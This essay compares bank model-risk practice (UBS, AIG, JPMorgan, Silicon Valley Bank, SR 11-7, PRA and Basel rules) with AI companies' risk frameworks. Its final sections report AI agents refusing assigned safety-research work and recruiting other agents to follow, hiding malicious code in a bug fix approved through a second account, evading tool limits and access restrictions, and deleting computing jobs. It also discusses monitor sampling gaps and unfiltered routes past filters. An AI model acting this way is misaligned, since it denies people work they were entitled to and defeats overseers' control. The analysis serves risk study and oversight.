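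In early 2008 UBS removed its US mortgage positions from its daily VaR calculation. According to *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, the bank said VaR was neither an adequate measure of such illiquid positions nor a suitable tool for controlling them. Its VaR then covered fewer positions, but readers knew which ones were left out.

### AIG and the cash it might have to hand over

The insurer American International Group (AIG) sold credit default swaps on the same kind of super-senior securities through its financial products subsidiary. In these contracts, AIG promised to cover losses if the securities defaulted, in exchange for a fee.

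AIG used a model designed by Gary Gorton, a finance professor, to decide which credit default swaps to sell. An executive at the AIG subsidiary that sold them later described the model in *Testimony of Andrew Forster Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010). It estimated the chance that defaults on the bonds underlying a security would cause losses in the layer the swap protected. It assumed a recession worse than any since the Second World War, lower ratings for some of the bonds, and little recovery from any that defaulted. Under those assumptions, a loss looked extremely unlikely.

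But the model did not estimate the securities' market value, and many of the contracts required AIG to post cash collateral when that value fell. Suppose an insurer has protected $50 billion of securities and must post collateral equal to their full fall in value. If the price drops by 20%, the insurer must find $10 billion in cash, even if none of the securities has missed a payment. If rating agencies respond by downgrading the insurer, its contracts may require still more collateral when borrowing is hardest.

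AIG's trading partners began asking for collateral around July 2007, and Goldman Sachs made the largest demand. The two sides argued about prices for months because, by the fall, hardly anyone was trading the securities. According to Forster, AIG spent months developing its own valuation model and was using it in these disputes by December 2007, long after it had sold the protection. The House Oversight Committee (2012) recounts that the three main rating agencies downgraded AIG on September 15, 2008, because of the rising calls for collateral. The government rescue eventually grew to $182 billion. Apart from the swaps, AIG's insurance businesses had also lost money by lending out securities and investing the cash they received in mortgage bonds.

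The people who negotiated the contracts must have known about the collateral terms, and the subsidiary had staff to handle collateral calls, but the estimate that executives used to approve deals did not reflect that knowledge. AIG's former chief executive, Martin Sullivan, told the inquiry that he learned of the portfolio only in 2007 and that the reports he received "didn't indicate any problems", according to City A.M.'s *AIG's Sullivan says risks were not clear*. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a report based on the default model would have looked reassuring.

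Some staff did worry about the mortgages themselves. Forster began asking in July 2005 about deals full of loans to borrowers with poor credit, and by early 2006 the subsidiary had decided to stop selling new protection on subprime mortgages. It kept the old contracts without hedging them, because the model implied that the risk was remote. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that warning signs had appeared a year before the rescue but that Federal Reserve officials became acutely aware of AIG's condition only in September 2008.

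AIG's severe assumptions also illustrate a warning that supervisors later put into SR 11-7, that a cautious setting in a wrong model may not be cautious. Assuming a worse recession made AIG's estimate of defaults more cautious, but because the model estimated only defaults, it would have left out collateral however severe the assumed recession.

### JPMorgan's new VaR model

About nine months after SR 11-7 took effect, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, a trading unit, ran into trouble with a portfolio of credit derivatives. These contracts were similar to AIG's swaps but mostly tied to company debt. The unit's London trader held such large positions that rivals called him the "London Whale". A US Senate subcommittee investigated and put the 2012 losses at $6.2 billion or more.

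In January 2012 the office's VaR exceeded its limit for several days and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. At the end of the month the bank approved a new VaR model for the office, which it had already been preparing. The office's VaR immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not reduced their positions. Over the first quarter the portfolio grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion in face value.

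The bank's own task force later found that the new model ran on spreadsheets, that staff copied data into them by hand, and that one formula was wrong. The formula was supposed to divide the change in a price by the average of the old and new prices, but it divided by their sum. For a price that rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 4.8% (10 ÷ 210) instead of 9.5% (10 ÷ 105). The error probably halved the measured volatility. The model's developer had never built a VaR model before, and the bank's reviewers had approved it after only limited back-testing.

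SR 11-7 covered this situation quite closely. Banks were supposed to validate a material change before using it, and to run the old and new versions side by side and compare both with actual results. The supervisors also predicted that users would be slow to question a model that helped them. In May 2012 JPMorgan went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

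Correcting the well-known spreadsheet error would have left most of the risk unmeasured. VaR did not include the cost of exiting positions so large that the bank's own selling would move the price, and both the old and new VaR figures were far below the $6.2 billion loss.

Other measures did show the problem. The office broke its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. In late February, a separate measure of possible losses over a year reached $6.3 billion, and a risk manager in the office dismissed the calculation as "garbage". So someone at JPMorgan had a good estimate of the missing risk more than two months before the bank told investors about its losses, but nobody in the office was both willing to believe it and able to make the traders cut their positions.

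### Silicon Valley Bank's longer deposits

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. As these customers raised money, its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, and the bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds. Bonds lose value when interest rates rise, and rates rose fast from early 2022. By the end of that year, the bank had about $15 billion of unrealized losses on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, nearly as much as its equity of about $16 billion.

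The bank did have a model for this risk, which estimated how much the bank's economic value, its assets minus its liabilities, would change if interest rates moved. The estimate depended on how long the bank expected depositors to stay. When rates rise, deposits on which a bank still pays little interest are a valuable source of funding, and the longer the bank expects to keep them, the more of its bond losses they offset.

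In a simplified example, a bank has $100 million of bonds, $90 million of deposits and $10 million of equity. The bonds lose 6% of their value for each percentage point that rates rise, so a two-point rise costs $12 million. If the bank assumes that its deposits behave like two-year loans, it counts a gain of $3.6 million on them, and the net loss is $8.4 million, or 84% of its equity. If it assumes five years, the gain is $9 million and the net loss is $3 million, or 30% of its equity, even though its bonds and deposits are the same.

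Silicon Valley Bank made a change of this kind in April 2022. It had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. After studying its deposits, the bank assumed they would stay longer, which lowered the measured risk. In its April 2023 review of the bank's failure, the Federal Reserve called the new assumptions poorly supported and said the change had not reduced the risk on the balance sheet.

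The bank treated deposits as a long-term source of money, and the most important gap in its model was the possibility that depositors would all leave together. Most were connected businesses, and about 94% of the deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so they had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and asked for $100 billion more the day after, when regulators closed the bank.

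The bank's staff and its Federal Reserve examiners knew enough to intervene. The staff could see the breached limits. The examiners had noted weaknesses in the bank's handling of interest-rate risk from 2020 on but delivered a formal finding about it only in November 2022. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed. The Federal Reserve blamed its own supervisors as well as the bank's managers for acting too slowly.

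### Omissions, misuse and ignored warnings

All four companies relied on a calculation that left out something important, but the omission didn't play the same part in each loss.

| Company | Left out of the calculation | Error or misuse | Warning that went unheeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | Price falls beyond the thin hedge | Staff treated AAA securities of very different kinds alike | Auditors' point about sudden losses |
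| AIG | Cash owed when market prices fell | Managers used a default model to judge the whole danger | Doubts about mortgages, which stopped new sales but led to no hedging |
| JPMorgan | Cost of selling very large positions | A faulty spreadsheet, approved after thin testing | Over 330 limit breaches and a $6.3 billion estimate |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Depositors leaving together | Managers changed an assumption when the risk was over its limit | Breached limits and examiners' concerns |

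AIG is the clearest case of an omitted risk, because its main model could not have produced a figure for collateral however well it was run. UBS is the next clearest. At JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank, people changed how they measured a risk after it had exceeded a limit, and kept taking the risk. A manager with the authority to enforce the existing limits would have helped those two banks more than better lists of missing factors.

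We can't tell from these cases how well SR 11-7 worked. Two banks lost a lot of money by failing to follow it, which shows that guidance alone isn't enough. But nobody has counted the bad models that validators stopped, because people rarely investigate losses that didn't happen. The cases are also famous because they went wrong. Most banks' models leave out many things that never cause a loss, and a bank that tried to include them all would never finish a model.

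### What carries over to AI

If an AI company reports risk after safeguards and treats its filters as a complete hedge against biological misuse, the underlying danger can drop out of its reports, much as $50 billion of securities did at UBS. While Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors, a reader would have learned more from two risk figures, one assuming the filters worked and one assuming they didn't, than from a single grade for residual risk.

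AI companies can also adopt the rule about running old and new methods side by side. They often have good reasons to change a measure, such as AI models becoming too good for a test, but the change can lower the measured risk without making anyone safer. If Anthropic did move innocent mistakes out of its misalignment threat model, it could have published grades under both the old and new scopes. The same goes for OpenAI, which was rewriting its framework just as one of its AI models showed signs of reaching the highest cybersecurity threshold. A rewrite may well be an improvement, and JPMorgan's old VaR model also had flaws that justified looking for a better one. Publishing both results once would let outsiders judge whether the new measure was better or just produced a lower risk estimate.

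AIG answered one question carefully and then mistakenly acted as if it had answered another. An AI company could make the same mistake with a test of whether its AI model helps beginners make a known pathogen. A low score is good evidence about beginners and that pathogen, but little evidence about experts, or about thieves who steal the AI model and retrain it. The simple remedy in SR 11-7 is to write beside each result what people may and may not use it for.

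Effective challenge also applies to frontier AI, but it is harder to arrange there. Many of the people who understand frontier AI models best work for, and own shares in, the companies that make them. Expert reviewers inside a company may lack independence, and independent reviewers outside it may lack access to the AI model or the power to delay a release.

Back-testing carries over to AI least well, because AI companies have so few catastrophes to check their estimates against. Under SR 11-7, a bank that lacks the data to validate a model should state that limitation, tell senior managers, and add other controls. The same steps would therefore apply to nearly every estimate of catastrophic AI risk. A yearly review is also less suitable for an AI model that its developer may replace within months than for a model that a bank uses for a decade.

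SR 11-7's definition of a model is another obstacle. It covered methods based on expert judgment only if they produced a number, so Murray and colleagues' estimates of cybercrime would have counted, but Anthropic's grades of "low" and "very low" probably would not. The supervisors added that qualitative methods should also have rigorous controls. That is a better rule for AI companies than the definition, which would let a company avoid scrutiny by replacing its numbers with verbal grades.

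Banks can also hold capital against risks their models omit. That capital can cover trading losses, but money can't reverse a pandemic. Bank supervisors can examine a bank's models directly, whereas outside review of AI companies' risk reports is much newer and less extensive.

### Whether such guidance mostly produces paper

Critics of bank-style guidance argue that it would give AI companies many documents and little insight. The American Banker columnist similarly worries that banks' AI committees and lists of approved tools will create the appearance of control. Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had an internal audit department before both companies collapsed after accounting scandals, but the columnist says neither body was designed to challenge anybody. The columnist wants more governance, not less, but these examples support the critics' argument equally well.

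The UBS case is better evidence for them because investigators looked at how the bank's controls worked in practice. The regulator found that the bank's systems produced a lot of information but no early warning of the main danger. It also describes a tendency to do risk checks as quickly and sparingly as possible, because the traders found them tedious and obstructive. More forms would probably have strengthened that tendency.

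Paperwork also takes up the time of people who could be looking for problems. Suppose a bank has 1,000 models and a proper review takes one person two weeks. Reviewing them all each year takes 2,000 weeks of work, or more than 40 full-time staff. If 50 of the models carry most of the danger, the bank could review only those 50, spend ten weeks on each, and need about a quarter of the staff. This is the best argument for SR 26-2's emphasis on materiality, and for letting an AI company concentrate on a few risks. But somebody has to choose the 50 before the reviews begin, and UBS might not have included its $50 billion holding.

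The critics are right about documents that record only that a check took place. But some of the documents missing in these cases would have been very short. UBS's managers needed one line giving the face value of the super-senior securities, and AIG's needed an estimate of the cash due if prices fell by 20%. At JPMorgan, one page could have shown the old and new VaR figures and the size of the positions.

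An AI company could apply the bank supervisors' test of influence to its reviews by recording what each one changed, such as a threshold, a safeguard or a release date. One review that changes nothing may mean that everything was in order, but if twenty in a row change nothing, the company should consider whether its reviewers are able to object.

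## How banks charge for risks their models omit

SR 11-7 and its successor mainly help banks check the models they already have. UK supervisors also expect banks to list the risks their trading models leave out, estimate how much they could lose from each, and hold capital against it. They call these "risks not in VaR". Capital is money, mostly from shareholders, that can absorb losses before the bank's creditors lose anything. It is expensive to raise, so each omitted risk costs the bank money until the model includes it.

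### The UK procedure

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, first published its expectations in December 2013. Under the current version, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Market risk* (2020), a bank that calculates capital with its own models does the following:

1. At least once a quarter, it lists every risk that its VaR model misses or captures poorly.
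2. It records how large each item is compared with the total.
3. It sizes each item with a separate VaR or, if that isn't appropriate, with a stress test.
4. It holds capital against the sum.
5. It recalculates the items that make up at least 90% of the charge every month, or more often if they change quickly.

The list also covers risks other than missing prices. A desk may own a company's bonds and also hold insurance against the company's default. If the model assumes that the two always move together, it omits basis risk, the risk that they don't. A model can also include two factors but omit the extra loss when both move at once. The PRA also wants banks to list event risks, which might include a country suddenly abandoning a fixed exchange rate.

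The bank draws up the list, but the PRA reviews it and can require the bank to add factors, which provides some effective challenge from outside the bank.

The second step will matter more from 2028, when banks will need to hold capital only against the omissions they judge material. This should save work on trivial items, provided banks don't use the VaR model itself to judge which omissions are material, a method that would have failed at UBS.

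In the third step, the bank calculates both an ordinary VaR and a "stressed" VaR, which uses prices from a period of market turmoil. If there are too few prices for either, the bank chooses a severe but relevant market move and calculates the resulting loss. The PRA expects this stress test to be at least as conservative as the model's treatment of comparable factors. The charge is normally based on a three-month average, so a bank can't avoid much of it by selling a position the day before the quarter ends.

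Banks also have a small incentive to disclose early the risks their models omit. If a bank's losses exceed VaR on too many days, its capital requirement goes up. But the bank can ask the PRA to disregard a day when the loss came from a risk outside the model, provided it already held capital against that risk.

Once a bank has enough data on an omitted factor, it can add the factor to its model. It has to notify the PRA, in advance if the change is large. The bank has a financial reason to make the change, because the PRA doesn't let losses on one omitted factor offset gains on another, whereas a model can offset them.

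### Adding up the omitted risks

Suppose a trading desk has a VaR of $20 million, and the bank estimates the risk from two omitted factors at $6 million and $8 million. The total depends on how likely the bank thinks the three losses are to occur together.

| Method | Charge for the pair | Total | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add everything | $14 million | $34 million | All three have their bad days together |
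| Basel formula for the pair | $11.6 million | $31.6 million | The two omitted factors are partly related |
| Treat the pair as independent | $10 million | $30 million | A bad day for one omitted factor says nothing about the other |

The PRA expects the first method. The $10 million in the last row is √(6² + 8²), which is exact if the changes follow a normal distribution. This method still adds the full $10 million to the main VaR, so it assumes that losses from the omitted factors occur on the same days as losses in the rest of the portfolio. If the two omitted factors and the rest of the portfolio were all independent, the total would be √(20² + 6² + 8²), or about $22.4 million.

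The middle row uses a formula from the international rules described below:

√[(0.6 × (6 + 8))² + (1 − 0.6²) × (6² + 8²)] = 11.6

This is the same as assuming a correlation of 0.36 between the two factors.

The choice of how to combine the charges makes little difference with two factors but largely determines the total with many. A hundred omitted factors charged at $1 million each come to $100 million by simple addition, about $60 million by the Basel formula, and $10 million if they are all independent.

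The best assumption depends on why the factors might move. One company's accounting fraud has little to do with another's, so independence is a reasonable assumption for risks specific to single companies. It is a poor assumption for prices that all fall when frightened investors sell whatever they can. Simple addition covers that case, but it overcharges a bank whose omitted factors offset each other.

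Addition can also understate the total when the risks are rare. Suppose two unrelated bets each have a 0.9% chance of losing $10 million on a given day. Each has a 99% VaR of zero because the loss comes on fewer than 1% of days, so the two VaRs add up to zero. But the chance that at least one bet loses is about 1.8%, so the VaR of the two together is $10 million. Leaving out several rare risks because each looks negligible on its own can therefore omit a large combined risk.

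### The Basel test for missing data

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes international standards that its members put into their own law. Its newer rules for trading set capital using expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 2.5% of outcomes, instead of VaR. Expected shortfall does capture the two rare bets, at $3.6 million each and $7.2 million together.

The new rules also introduce the non-modellable risk factor, a price or rate with too little data behind it for a bank to model it reliably. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, a factor can go into the model only if the bank can find one of the following:

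- at least 24 real prices in a year, with at least four in every 90-day period
- at least 100 real prices in the past 12 months

The bank may count only one real price per day, which must be a price at which somebody traded or a quote at which somebody was committed to trade. The valuations that banks exchange when they settle collateral don't count. Excluding them is sensible because the two sides can disagree about them, as AIG and Goldman Sachs did for a long time.

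Any fixed test produces some odd results. A bond that trades twice a month passes, but one with 99 prices in the first eight months of the year and none in the last four fails. One more price in those eight months would have met the second criterion. The Basel Committee therefore treats the count as a minimum. Banks must also show that their data are accurate, up to date and representative, and supervisors can exclude a risk factor that passed if they aren't satisfied.

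If a risk factor fails the test, the bank removes it from the model and calculates a separate charge for it. The bank must estimate its loss on that factor in a severe scenario that is at least as prudent as the model's own standard and based on a 12-month period of stress. It must also assume that exiting the position would take at least 20 days, whereas the model assumes 10 days for shares in a large company. If daily price changes are independent, losses grow with the square root of time, so for these shares the longer period alone raises the estimated loss by about 41%.

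If a bank can't produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must base the charge on the maximum possible loss, according to the capital chapter of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*. Suppose a bank owns $40 million of a bond that rarely trades. If the supervisor accepts a scenario in which the price falls by 15%, the bank bases the charge on a loss of $6 million. Otherwise, it bases the charge on a loss of the full $40 million.

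Under these rules, a risk still counts when the bank lacks data on it, and the lack of data raises the charge. The bank can lower the charge by finding more prices, which makes it better informed, or by selling the position, which makes it safer.

OpenAI's rule that a tracked risk must be measurable gives the company less reason to develop a test for a danger than a bank has to look for prices. An AI company could follow the banks' principle by requiring stronger safeguards when it knows less about a risk. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, but for a risk it was already tracking. The banking rules also apply the principle to risks that a bank's model omits.

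The Basel charge covers only one weakness in a model, a shortage of prices, so the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) will keep its own "risks not in models" regime on top of it from 2028. In *Market risk* (2026), the PRA also asks banks to keep a single inventory of everything that might make their models' results unreliable, including numbers set by judgment, data borrowed from similar products, and shortcuts in how the models calculate prices. Banks should have a formal process for telling senior managers about these limitations and be able to show the PRA the inventory readily.

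### Where the rules stand at the end of 2026

The Basel Committee's version of these rules took effect in January 2023, but by the start of December 2026 the UK, the EU and the US had not yet used the data test to set banks' capital. Each has worried that moving first would put its banks at a disadvantage.

The UK's final rules bring in most of the Basel package on January 1, 2027, and the part on banks' own trading models a year later. In June 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority proposed softening the trading-model rules and asked for comments by September 18 (*Basel 3.1*, 2026).

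The EU has postponed its trading rules twice, and they are now due to start on January 1, 2027. In June 2026 the Commission added three years of relief, including a multiplier that offsets the increase in capital requirements for banks the new rules would hurt. *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* presents the relief as a way to keep competition fair while other countries delay. The European Parliament and the Council had at least three months to object.

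American regulators abandoned a 2023 proposal after a backlash and published a new one in March 2026. It would revise the rules for banks' own trading models and add a standard formula alongside them (Federal Reserve, 2026). The regulators expect the package, together with changes to stress testing, to reduce capital requirements modestly, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that it had no deadline, which makes it hard for risk managers to get money to prepare. Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected a final vote that month.

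### Cost and caution

Banks complain that the Basel approach costs too much. A bank can avoid it by using the regulators' standard formula, which the Bank of England describes as simpler but says typically requires more capital. The PRA found that a "surprisingly small number" of firms planned to use their own models under the new rules. The consultancy PwC's *PRA recalibrates FRTB-IMA* (2026) attributes this to longstanding complaints about the expense and complexity of getting a model approved.

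This objection is serious even for someone who doesn't mind banks paying more. The PRA expects only banks with their own models to list the risks those models omit. If the charge for omissions is so heavy that banks give up their models, fewer banks will look for omissions.

The other main complaint is that the charge is too cautious, and the PRA partly agrees. In data from a Basel Committee study, non-modellable factors account for a "material portion" of the capital that banks would need under the new approach. The test also classes many more factors as non-modellable than the PRA would expect from its older regime. One reason is that it treats prices that are rarely observed much like prices that are never observed. The rules may also charge banks twice for the same problem, because the model already includes a longer selling time for assets that rarely trade.

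In response, the PRA has proposed to cut the minimum from 24 prices a year to 16 for factors that already have a long selling period. It would keep the requirement of four prices in every 90 days. A year contains four separate 90-day periods, so this requirement already implies at least 16 prices, and the new minimum would add nothing to it. The concession looks modest, because a factor would still need regular trading throughout the year to pass.

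Under a second proposal, a factor with too few prices but otherwise good data would stay in the model and also carry an extra charge. The bank would calculate that charge as if all such factors were independent, as in the $10 million calculation for the pair in the example above. The Basel Committee allows this assumption only for risks specific to one company, and only if the bank shows that it is appropriate. The PRA would allow it for the new category whether or not the risks are specific to one company.

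The PRA argues that its proposal would separate thinly traded factors from those that nobody can model. That seems right, and keeping the thinly traded factors in the model gives some protection. But the proposal's assumption that they are independent is doubtful, because in a crisis buyers may disappear from all of these thin markets at once. With a hundred such factors of $1 million each, the extra charge would be $10 million under the proposal, compared with about $60 million under the Basel formula.

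The PRA estimates that its whole set of changes would benefit firms by £1.8 million to £60 million a year. The range is wide, presumably because nobody knows how many banks would return to using models.

### Factors nobody thought of

A bank can charge itself only for the omitted risks it has listed, and the people who write the list may miss the same risks as the people who built the model. Regulators try to address this in several ways.

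The Basel Committee's rules set a minimum for what a bank's model must cover. It must include every factor in the regulators' standard formula, unless the bank can justify the omission to its supervisor. It must also have separate factors for the extra yield that companies pay on their bonds. The desk in the earlier example would break the rules, because its model covered only government yields. The Committee doesn't allow banks to use their own models for securitised products, such as the mortgage securities that caused UBS's heavy losses.

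Banks can also identify omitted risks by comparing the risk model's inputs with those of the formulas traders use to value options and bonds. If a trader's formula uses expected dividends and the risk model doesn't, dividends are an omitted factor, and the bank must justify the omission to its supervisor. This comparison is useful largely because a clerk could make it without any special imagination.

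The last answer is a test that can detect missing risks without a list of them. Each day, the bank compares the desk's profit or loss with the profit or loss its risk model would have produced. If the two diverge, the model is missing something. This helps with a gap in the Basel rules, which let a bank leave some factors out of both the model and the separate charge if its supervisor doesn't object. The bank must also leave those factors out of the model's daily profit or loss, which makes the mismatch easier to see.

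Under the PRA's final rules, a desk would lose permission to use its model if it failed this test after a one-year trial period. Firms have complained that the test doesn't always distinguish good models from poor ones, and the PRA now proposes extending the trial to three years. Under the proposal, no desk would automatically lose permission for failing the test until 2031.

These checks would still miss some of the losses described earlier. The daily comparison can't detect a factor that hasn't moved yet. Comparing formulas doesn't help if the traders have overlooked the same danger as the risk managers. The rules also cover only the trading positions that a bank has permission to model. Silicon Valley Bank could have followed every step without having to list the possibility that its depositors would all leave in the same week.

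## Finding omitted risks

An AI company can't build safeguards against a risk it hasn't noticed, just as a bank can't hold capital against one. A company looking for omitted risks can start by reading what other people have written, which takes little effort, and then examine its own models and records and question the people who work with them. Each method finds some omissions well and is nearly useless for others, so a company that relies on only one will keep missing the same risks.

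### Checking outside lists

The easiest way to find a category of risk missing from a framework is to compare the framework with someone else's list. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) recommends published catalogs such as the AI Risk Repository, which gathers risks from dozens of earlier classifications. It would let developers leave a known risk out of their assessments only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it would require them to justify and document each exclusion.

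Campos and colleagues' rule reverses the burden of proof in OpenAI's five criteria, under which a risk stays off the tracked list until it meets all of them. Scientists agree on so little about AI that the rule would exclude almost nothing. That makes it unworkable for deciding which risks can halt a release but reasonable for deciding which risks to examine, since a first look may take only an afternoon.

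The EU's Code of Practice also requires a search. Companies that sign it must always assess its four named risks (weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control), and they must look for others in three steps:

1. Compile a list of risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
2. Analyze each risk's nature and sources, such as how fast the harm would spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether it comes from the model's abilities, its tendencies or the way people can use it.
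3. Decide which of the risks are "systemic", and assess those as well as the named ones.

In the first step, the company has to consider general research, anything relevant from the EU's AI Office and its scientific advisers, and information about its own and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. The Code's examples of other risks include major accidents, concentration of power, and threats to public mental health and privacy. The rail collision described earlier and a chatbot that worsens its users' delusions should therefore at least become candidates.

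The company can still drop both in the third step. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a company could argue that harm to mental health doesn't qualify because weaker chatbots cause just as much of it. This may be a good legal argument, but the harm could still be large. OpenAI's compliance document currently covers only the four named risks, which may be the honest result of a thorough search.

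Outside lists are good for finding missing categories, but not the other three kinds of omission. A company can find "biological weapons" on almost every list, but it can't learn from any of them which of its own systems lacks a filter.

### Working backwards from a disaster

To find a missing route to a harm, a team can start with the harm and ask what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes. Nuclear engineers call the resulting diagram a fault tree. They combine it with event trees, which run forward from an initial fault to its possible consequences. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to use both.

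Suppose the disaster is that a terrorist gets detailed help with a biological weapon from a company's model. The model has to know enough to help, and its answer has to reach the terrorist. An answer could get through in several ways:

- The filter checks the conversation but fails to recognize the danger.
- The conversation never passes through the filter.
- The terrorist runs a stolen copy of the model that has no filter.

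A team that tests only the filter will learn only about the first possibility. To investigate the second, it has to list everyone who can use the model without the filter, such as employees, contractors, outside testers and customers with exemptions.

Even a small unfiltered route can greatly increase the number of dangerous requests that get through. Suppose people make 1,000 dangerous requests a year and the filter stops 95% of those it checks. If it checks all of them, 50 get through. If 5% of the requests take an unfiltered route, all 50 of those get through, along with about 48 of the other 950. The total almost doubles, to about 98, although the filter is as accurate as before.

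People drawing a fault tree tend to stop when they reach a safeguard they trust. UBS's staff did something similar when they treated a thinly hedged position as fully hedged. A team can partly correct for this by adding a branch under every safeguard for the case where it isn't running. Fault trees work less well for gradual harms, which have no single event to start from. A team could instead start from an end state, such as a government that reads all its citizens' messages, and ask what would have to happen first, but it would still have to think of the end state.

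### Testing a model without a fixed target

Most safety tests look for known dangers, but in open-ended red-teaming, testers explore a model without restricting themselves to a list of risks. Campos and colleagues make this a separate step because it can reveal risk factors that nobody considered during risk modeling.

Their example is a model that can read very long documents. Suppose analysts judge its biological risk by what it learned in training, and find that it knows little. A tester then pastes in research papers, and the model combines them into useful instructions. Biological risk was already on the list, but the analysts had missed a source of the model's knowledge, so they have to revise their estimate.

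Campos and colleagues want both staff and outsiders to look for omitted risks, with enough expertise, time and access to explore the model systematically. They also want companies to promise not to suppress what outsiders find. A quick review would identify the serious findings, which would then get a full risk analysis. Most other risk modeling can happen before a company trains the model, but this search needs the trained model, so it can conflict with the release schedule.

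Testers can also discover an unexpected danger while testing for something else, if they review everything the model did and not just its score. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, models took action against real targets on the internet in ten of the runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for a public software project and used a second account to approve it.

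The number of runs also mattered. If such behavior was equally likely in every run, a team that ran the challenge only five times would have had about a 35% chance of seeing it. Models that recognize a test and behave better during it are harder still to catch. Even a perfect test of the model can't show whether the company has connected its filters everywhere.

By the end of 2025, few companies had promised to search for unknown risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for identifying risks was 16%, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to find unknown risks.

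The scorers have an interest in the benchmark because they did the work at SaferAI and based their criteria on Campos and colleagues' framework, which is also mostly SaferAI's work. Murray, Campos and Papadatos helped write both papers. A company can therefore lose points for managing risk differently from how SaferAI recommends. For example, the criteria for unknown risks center on open-ended red-teaming, so a company that searched for them mainly by studying incidents might score poorly.

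Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. The near-zero scores are good evidence that most frameworks didn't promise an open-ended search, but weaker evidence that nobody was searching. A high score doesn't guarantee good practice either. When Anthropic ranked first in December 2025, its biological filters had been off on its contractors' platforms for seven months.

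### Reading misuse and incident records

Once people are using a model, its developer can compare what goes wrong with what the framework covers. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, groups misuse into seven areas, including cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, and scams and fraud. Anthropic's safety policy has no threat model for any of these four, so an auditor could use those headings as candidates for the list of omitted risks.

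Minor incidents are useful for the same reason. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of misbehavior:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

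Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did minimal harm and were much less serious than its models' earlier hacking incidents. An analyst who sorted them by severity would probably forget them. But they point to a risk that frameworks may omit, which is that AI agents break other people's rules while doing ordinary work. Millions of agents could do a lot of damage this way even if no single case were serious.

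When a company finds one gap, it should check whether others have the same cause. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found four cybersecurity evaluations in which models had reached the open internet, all built by the same outside partner. After finding the first, a reviewer could have checked that partner's other work next.

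A count of incidents also means little unless readers know where the company looked. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In a letter to the company, the office of US congressman Greg Casar asked which models, dates and types of test those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been no other incidents. Any company that reports a search should answer those questions without being asked.

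Monitoring often covers only a sample. Anthropic's monitor checks 0.2% of some internal traffic in which models use tools. Even if it detected every problem in its sample, it would have only an 18% chance of catching a behavior that occurred 100 times, and an 86% chance if the behavior occurred 1,000 times. This rate is adequate for finding common faults but poor for rare ones that could be catastrophic.

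Accidents reveal some of the other omitted risks. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August document, observes that Anthropic's detection systems were almost never the first to detect the failures it describes. In one case, a group of Claude agents was supposed to invent new kinds of harmful training data for a safety experiment. One agent objected, decided only to polish existing methods, and recorded this in a shared notebook, and others followed it. The automated scores stayed normal, and the researchers found out three days later, when somebody wondered why progress was slow and read the notebook. In another case, an unmonitored agent deleted many computing jobs, and people noticed that the jobs were gone.

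### Asking staff, experts and critics

The people who run a system often know about weaknesses that the framework's writers don't. A general question, such as "Are there any risks we have missed?", will mostly bring up risks already in the news. It is better to ask each system's manager who can use the model there, which safeguards apply, and how the manager knows they are working. Staff should answer in private before they meet, because otherwise junior people may just agree with their managers.

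Specialists in other fields can find dangers that AI researchers wouldn't recognize. For its August report, Anthropic asked about AI's effect on fields such as biotechnology, energy and weapons development. Its estimate of a 10% acceleration in robotics came from one interviewee, according to thezvi. One knowledgeable person's judgment is enough to list a risk as a candidate, though removing it would require agreement from others.

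If two groups search independently, a company can also estimate how many risks both have missed. Suppose one group names 20 risks, the other names 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second group found half of the risks on the first group's list. If its 15 risks are also half of all risks, the total is about 30. Together the groups have named 25, so about five remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate will be too low if the groups think alike, as two teams of AI researchers probably would, so one group should come from outside the field.

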